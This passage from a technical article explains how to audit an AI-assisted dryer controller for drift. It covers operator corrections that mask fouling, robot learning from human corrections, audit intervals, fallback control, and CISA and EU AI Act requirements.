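Fouling and a new material can both lower *g* to 0.19. If the plant runs some of the old material again, *g* will return to 0.20 in a clean dryer but not in a fouled one. If someone classifies fouling as a model error, engineers will retrain the model with *g* = 0.19, and product quality will be fine but the dryer will stay dirty. This may be sensible if the next shutdown for cleaning is months away, but the change needs an expiry date, because the retrained model would overdry the product once the dryer is clean.

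A correction that looks like a preference may have a good reason. Boder notes that a controller may lack a limit that operators consider important, in which case engineers should add it. In other cases, a crew has missed its training or an operator prefers to run the unit by hand.

Replying to the operator is easy to neglect, but operators who never hear back will probably stop reporting. For the fouled dryer, the reply could be: "Your correction was right. The sensors are fine and the dryer needs cleaning. Keep the 5.3 °C until 2 June, then remove it." If the plant rejects a correction, the operator should hear why and have a chance to object. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* suggests that after a rejection, software could also invite the user to propose changes to its data or rules.

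### Robots that learn from corrections

Robotics researchers often train a model directly on people's corrections without first classifying their causes. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) introduced Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot and takes over when it seems about to fail. The robot then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with corrections getting half of the total weight in training. The robot's own actions in the about two seconds before each takeover get no weight, on the assumption that they caused the trouble.

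The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated tasks (fitting a nut onto a peg and hanging up a tool) and two real ones (inserting gears and packing a coffee pod). They reported that after three rounds of use and retraining, its success rates were 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than those of the best earlier methods, and that the robots needed less help over time. Only one person supervised each task, so the researchers caution that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

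*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) changed how people make the corrections. The person holds a handle on the robot's arm and pushes gently while it continues its own movement, so the system records only the difference between the corrected movement and the robot's own. A small second model learns these differences, including the forces involved, and adds them to the actions of the original model, which stays unchanged.

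The two tasks were flipping books upright on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys. The researchers collected 50 episodes with corrections for each task and tested each version of the robot 20 times.

| Result | Book flipping | Belt assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 20% |
| With the second model, trained on gentle corrections | 100% | 70% |
| With the second model, trained on full takeovers | 55% | 40% |
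| Average change from retraining on all the data | −1.67 points | +5 points |
| Average change from further training on corrections alone | −30 points | −15 points |

These are large gains, but with 20 trials, a result of 70% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 86%. Xu and colleagues also tried two designs of the second model and reported the better one for each task. The other design scored 75% on the books and 25% on the belt.

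In a plant, a standing bias is like the gentle correction, and manual mode is like the takeover. The bias leaves the model running and records exactly how much the operator added, which is a reason to prefer it to manual mode when both are safe. However, the robot results do not show that a dryer model would learn better from a bias.

### Why copying corrections can go wrong

Both robot systems assume that the person is right. This was easy to check in the experiments, because the book either stood up or fell over. It is harder to check in a dryer, where an unnecessary correction can still produce acceptable product.

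Suppose a cautious operator always adds 5 °C to the model's recommendation in a clean dryer. A model that copies the correction will recommend 185 °C for feed at 30% moisture. The operator adds another 5 °C, and the next version recommends 190 °C. The product's moisture falls from 9% to 8%, and it will fall further if the operator repeats the correction. Sirius's weighting would make this worse by discarding the model's correct recommendations just before each correction. If corrections made up 5% of the records, giving them half the total weight would also make each one count ten times as much.

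Retraining the dryer's formula on measured results avoids this problem. At 185 °C the product has 9% moisture, so *g* = (30 − 9) / (185 − 80) = 0.20, and the recommendation stays at 180 °C. The calculation must use the applied temperature, but *g* then reflects the dryer's response rather than the operator's preference.

Copying a workaround for a fault causes a different problem because it hides the fault. If the model learns to recommend 185.3 °C for the fouled dryer, the operator no longer needs to intervene. The gap between the recommended and applied temperatures, which showed that the dryer needed cleaning, then disappears. As fouling continues, operators add more heat and the model learns to do the same, until *g* falls below about 0.167 and feed at 30% moisture needs more than the 200 °C cap allows.

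The plant can reduce both risks by letting the model learn only from corrections that someone has checked and attributed to model errors. The training data also needs to include periods when operators agreed that no correction was necessary, or the model may learn to correct everything. Xu and colleagues included such periods as examples of zero correction. In a plant, however, a setting may go unchanged only because nobody was checking it.

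Frequent updates add another risk. When Xu and colleagues updated the second model after every ten new episodes, the person had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final version failed every book-flipping test. Training it once on all 50 episodes instead gave a 100% success rate.

If a plant uses learned corrections, it should keep them separate from the original model, as the robot system does. Engineers can then chart the correction over time and remove it after a repair. In the fouled dryer, the chart would still show +5.3 °C after the operator had stopped intervening.

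## How to combine the evidence in a regular audit

A correction of about 5 °C on the dryer's chart can have several causes, and each kind of evidence rules out only some of them. The table shows what an auditor would find in the illustration under each of five causes. The routine-data column uses the residual at the applied temperature, and "operator bias" means the signed bias from the override records.

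| Cause (illustration) | Replay | Physical test | Routine data | Operator bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software change (*g* becomes 0.2105) | Fails, 175 °C instead of 180 °C | Normal, 10.0% at 180 °C | Residual jumps to 1.05 points at the update | Jumps to +5 °C soon after the update |
| Sensor offset (feed sensor 1 point low) | Passes | Oven-dried feed sample is 1 point above the sensor | Residual of 1.00 points for wet and dry feed alike | +5 °C for every feed |
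| Plant fouling with compensation | Passes | Samples agree with the sensors, but product is 11.0% at 180 °C | Product on target, residual grows over months | Grows to +5.3 °C, less for drier feed |
| Changed operator habit | Passes | Normal | Residual zero, product at 9.0% | Changes on one date or with one crew |
| Feed outside the known range (a new material) | Passes on the stored inputs | Normal with the old material, 11.0% at 180 °C with the new one | Residual appears only with the new material | Comes and goes with the deliveries |

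The table works only if there is one cause at a time and the records are complete. Fouling and a new material look alike while the new material is running, so the auditor needs to know when each delivery went into the dryer. An alarm on feed moisture would help only if the new material is also wetter or drier than anything in the model's data.

### When the results conflict

The most important conflict is a passed replay and good product beside a growing operator bias. An auditor who counts two passes and one warning might report a healthy model. But a fouled dryer with an operator correcting it passes both checks, and the bias shows how much of the good result depends on the operator. The auditor should treat this combination as drift until someone finds another cause, starting with the cheapest check:

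1. Calculate the residual at the applied temperature from the raw sensor readings. If it is near zero, the likely cause is a preference, an outdated target or a bias that someone forgot to remove.
2. If it is not, oven-dry samples of feed and product. A disagreement with a sensor points to that sensor.
3. If the samples agree with the sensors, hold the dryer at 180 °C. Product at 11.0% points to the dryer or the material.
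4. Run some of the old material again to tell these two apart.

A failed replay and a shrinking operator bias can together be a good sign if engineers have retrained the model to suit the fouled dryer. The auditor then has to check that someone approved the change and gave it an expiry date. If the bias is shrinking while the product is getting wetter, this suggests that operators have stopped correcting a fault that is still there.

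Two faults can also cancel each other. Suppose the dryer is fouled and its feed sensor reads 1 point high. For feed at 30%, the sensor shows 31%, the model recommends 185 °C, and the product comes out at 10.05%. Replay passes, the operator makes no correction, and the residual is only 0.05 points. The fixed-setting test also passes, because the auditor runs it when the sensor shows 30%. The feed is then really at 29%, and the fouled dryer brings it to 10.0% at 180 °C.

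An oven-dried feed sample would reveal the sensor error. If the plant then repairs the sensor without retesting the dryer, the model will recommend 180 °C, the product will come out at 11.0%, and the repair will seem to have caused the fault. Every audit should therefore include an independent sample, even if everything else looks normal.

Agreement between tests is strong evidence only if the tests can be wrong independently. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises owners to understand how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. The same comparison is useful for the audit itself.

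Suppose the dryer is beyond its tolerance in one audit out of ten, and a test detects this 80% of the time but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other audits. In 1,000 audits, the test would raise 80 true alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of its alarms would be correct. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the probability that the dryer was beyond its tolerance would rise to about 97%. But if both tests relied on the same faulty product sensor, the second alarm would add almost no evidence.

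### How long to wait between audits

For gradual drift, the longest safe interval is

interval = tolerated error / drift rate − response time

The error here is the one the model would make without operator compensation. Suppose the dryer's error grows by 1 point a year, the plant tolerates 0.25 points, and a repair takes two months. The error reaches the tolerance after 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 years, or three months. The repair takes two of those months, so audits must be at most one month apart.

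In the worst case, drift starts just after an audit. The next audit finds it a month later, when the error is 0.08 points, and the error grows to 0.25 points by the time the repair is finished.

The formula assumes that the audit can detect an error of 0.08 points. A single fixed-setting test with a scatter of 0.1 points would usually miss an error that small, since it detects even a 0.28-point error only four times in five. A more careful calculation subtracts the smallest reliably detectable error from the tolerance, which leaves nothing for a single test. Averaging 16 tests lowers the detectable error to 0.07 points and leaves 0.18 years, or about 2.2 months, of which only five days remain after a two-month repair.

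Repairing faster helps more than running more tests. If the repair takes one month, the same 16 tests allow an interval of about five weeks. The plant could also correct the model much sooner by entering a temporary, approved value of *g* while it waits for a cleaning slot.

The drift rate should not be estimated from product moisture. If operators compensate well for a dryer's drift, the product stays at 10% moisture, so the estimated rate is zero and the plant appears never to need an audit. The residual at the applied temperature gives a better estimate, provided that independent samples support the sensor readings.

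Using the fastest recent drift is also safer than using the average. In the earlier record of overrides, *g* fell from 0.198 to 0.190 in two months, which added 0.8 points of uncompensated error. At that rate, drift would use up the tolerance in 19 days. If a repair takes two months, the formula then gives a negative interval, which means that no audit schedule would be enough and the plant would have to respond faster or accept a larger error.

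A newly installed model has no drift history, so monthly audits would be a cautious start for the dryer. The plant could lengthen the interval after several audits have shown slow drift.

### Events that need an audit, and faults that can't wait for one

Some events can change the dryer overnight, so they should trigger an audit regardless of the calendar.

| Event | First check | What else to look for |
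|---|---|---|
| Software update | Replay before and after the update | Someone has overwritten the commissioning outputs |
| Sensor replacement | Two known samples in the installed sensor | The software still uses the old sensor's range, or operators still correct for its error |
| Shutdown or cleaning | Fixed-setting test | An old bias is still in force and overdries the product |
| New feed | Feed samples and a step test on the new material | Feed moisture exceeds the range of the model's data |

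A notice from a supplier can be another trigger. CISA says AI vendors should disclose any indication that their product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and a plant could require this disclosure in its contract.

An event audit should change the date of the next regular audit only if it covers everything the regular audit does. If a software update in May leads only to a replay, the regular audit is still due on its original date, because the replay provides no information about fouling.

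Sudden faults also need continuous monitoring. Suppose the feed moisture sensor freezes at 30% and a delivery arrives with 34% moisture. The model keeps recommending 180 °C, and a clean dryer makes product at 14% moisture. If such faults start at random times, monthly audits would find them about 15 days later on average. An alarm for a reading that has stopped varying could detect this one within minutes.

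CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For the dryer, continuous checks should cover frozen, missing and impossible readings, sudden jumps in the automatic correction term, and time at the 200 °C cap. These checks don't replace the audit, because slow fouling can continue for months without triggering any of them.

### When the baseline already contains the correction

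Operators may already have been compensating when engineers recorded the baseline. If so, the baseline includes their corrections, and later charts show only what operators have added since.

Suppose the dryer was already partly fouled during the baseline period and operators were adding 3 °C on average. Fouling then gets worse and the correction reaches 5.3 °C. The CUSUM chart described earlier subtracts the baseline average, so it registers a shift of only 2.3 °C. This is below its allowance of 2.65 °C, so only chance scatter can trigger an alarm. With the same limit of 10 °C and independent daily scatter of 2 °C, that takes about three months on average, compared with about four days with a clean baseline.

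The *T*² chart has the same problem. Its expected temperature for feed at 30% is now 183 °C, so 185.3 °C in the fouled dryer gives a *T*² of 2.3², or about 5.3, which is below the 95% limit of 5.99 and sets off no alarm. When the plant cleans the dryer and the correction returns to zero, *T*² rises to 3² = 9 and the alarm goes off.

CISA recommends keeping "a known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour. Good product is not enough to establish such a state, but the plant can take several precautions:

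- Record the baseline soon after commissioning or cleaning, and check the sensors with independent samples.
- Repeat the fixed-setting test and confirm that it still gives the commissioning result.
- Chart the operator bias against zero. The recommended temperature is already a reference, so the chart needs a baseline only for the normal amount of scatter.
- Search the period for narrowed limits, lowered targets, edited inputs and slower feed, since a bias of zero does not rule these out.
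- Keep the original baseline when adding a newer one, for the same reason as the original reference outputs.

If no uncompensated period exists, the plant can run a short trial without operator corrections, within agreed limits. If that would be unsafe, it should label the baseline as compensated and record the size of the correction. Auditors can still use such a baseline to check whether performance has worsened, but not to establish that the model was right to begin with.

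### Who decides, and what they keep

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that an organizational chart does not prove human oversight. It lists better evidence, including a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening and an escalation route. IAPP is writing about the EU's AI Act, but the list applies to any plant.

At the dryer, the shift operator should be able to switch the model off without asking anyone. A process engineer can classify the cause and propose a repair. If the plant keeps running with known drift, the production manager should accept this in writing, with an end date. The engineer who tuned the model may be slow to suspect it, so someone else should do the audit.

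The audit file needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a preprint about software in general, Alenezi (2026) argues that reproducing a system's past behaviour requires its code, data, input definitions, model and computing environment, plus any prompts. For a control model, the file should also include the sensor calibrations, samples, operator corrections and cleaning dates, along with any failed or abandoned tests.

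CISA advises logging AI decisions under an identity separate from ordinary machine or user accounts. In the dryer, this would let an auditor tell whether the model or an operator set a temperature.

When a model passes, the manager who signs the audit should also see how likely the audit was to miss a problem. Alenezi makes a similar point about software checks, which can accept a bad system because they judge it from a limited sample. If the dryer's uncompensated error is exactly 0.25 points, a single fixed-setting test with a scatter of 0.1 will miss it about 29% of the time.

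### When to fall back to simpler control

CISA tells owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety limits. It also calls for a way to revert to traditional automation or manual control for every process that uses AI. The plant should agree on the thresholds in advance, because a crew with wet product on the belt has little time to debate them.

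In the illustration, the dryer might leave model control if any of these happens:

- Replay differs from its reference output by more than 0.5 °C at an ordinary input and nobody can explain it.
- The feed sensor and an oven-dried sample differ by more than 1 point.
- Two product samples in a row exceed 11.5% moisture.
- The feed leaves the range that engineers have tested.

The right fallback depends on the cause. For example, a printed table of temperatures from commissioning works after a bad software update, because the dryer is unchanged. In the fouled dryer, the table gives 180 °C and the product comes out at 11.0%, as it would with the uncorrected model. If the feed sensor is faulty and operators use its reading to look up the temperature, the sensor's error will carry over to the temperature they get from the table.

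A simple fallback controller that adds heat when the product is wet can handle both fouling and a faulty feed sensor, but not a faulty product sensor. The audit should test the fallback as well as the model, because switching to a fallback that depends on old settings or a doubtful sensor may not help.

Operators also need to practice manual control. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Manual fallback is of little use if nobody on the night shift has run the dryer by hand for two years.

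Before the model returns to service, it should pass a replay and whichever physical test addresses the original fault. A named person should approve its return, and the temperature should move from its current value to the model's recommendation in small steps.

### What the joint guidance advises

CISA and its partners published their voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. It covers operational technology, meaning systems that monitor or control physical equipment, and focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents. It may also apply to traditional statistical models, so a plant with conventional MPC can use parts of it. It does not specify an audit interval.

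On drift, it says that models may become less accurate when they receive data unlike their training data, and that changes to production processes can affect them. It says owners should log and monitor the inputs and outputs of AI components and set safe operating limits that help detect drift. Its worked example, a system that predicts equipment maintenance, uses statistical process control to find outliers in the predictions. The same method could catch a sudden change in the dryer model's recommendations, but not fouling.

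It asks owners to test AI on non-production systems before deployment and to keep validating it afterwards. It also suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. These checks come close to providing the independent reference that a sensor check needs.

It also advises owners to update models continuously with new operating data. A plant should follow this advice with care, because operators' corrections in the data can skew the retraining.

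Under the guidance, owners should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop and involve operators and engineers in important decisions. It lists detecting and correcting AI errors as a benefit of human oversight. Those corrections can also hide drift, so the regular review sessions that CISA recommends with vendors, governance boards and operators should examine the operator bias.

### What EU law requires

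The EU AI Act is binding, but its main logging and monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI intended as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not AI that controls a dryer in an ordinary factory.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 (National Law Review) to 2 December 2027.

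The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new definition. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that only lowers the cost of district heating would therefore probably not count, unless a wrong temperature could hurt someone.

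The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to help with such cases, but they are not binding. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as treating AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes functions that only inform or optimise. A plant should not rely on that reading alone, because classification under the amended law also depends on what happens when the system fails.

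For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organizations that use the AI. They must:

- monitor the system according to its instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months;
- suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think that the system may present a risk within the meaning of the Act.

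System providers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. They need a plan for monitoring their systems after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027.

Six months is a legal minimum and often too short for a drift audit. At 1 point a year, the dryer's error grows by half a point in that time. The duty covers logs that the AI system generates, which may not include changes an operator makes in another controller. A plant that wants to detect compensation should keep both the system's logs and the records of operator changes for at least one full cleaning cycle, and the commissioning records for as long as the model is in use.

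Many older models may be exempt from these duties. If a high-risk system was already in service before its duties began to apply, the European Union regulation covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A frozen model can drift for years without a design change. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

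For AI in machinery, the regulation moves most of the requirements into the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on logs and monitoring after sale. They could affect a dryer sold with an AI safety component, even though the dryer is not critical infrastructure.

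The draft Annex 22 on AI in medicine manufacturing would become part of the EU's good manufacturing practice guide. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), the guide helps interpret the binding duties set by EU legislation. According to notes from a February meeting, published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), the draft had received about 1,300 comments, was under revision and should appear in final form by the end of the year. Scilife, a software vendor, says the fourth-quarter target is for sending the text to the European Commission, not for adopting it. Until the annex is adopted, manufacturers have Annex 11 on computerised systems, which European Pharmaceutical Review says was last substantively updated in 2011, without machine learning in mind.
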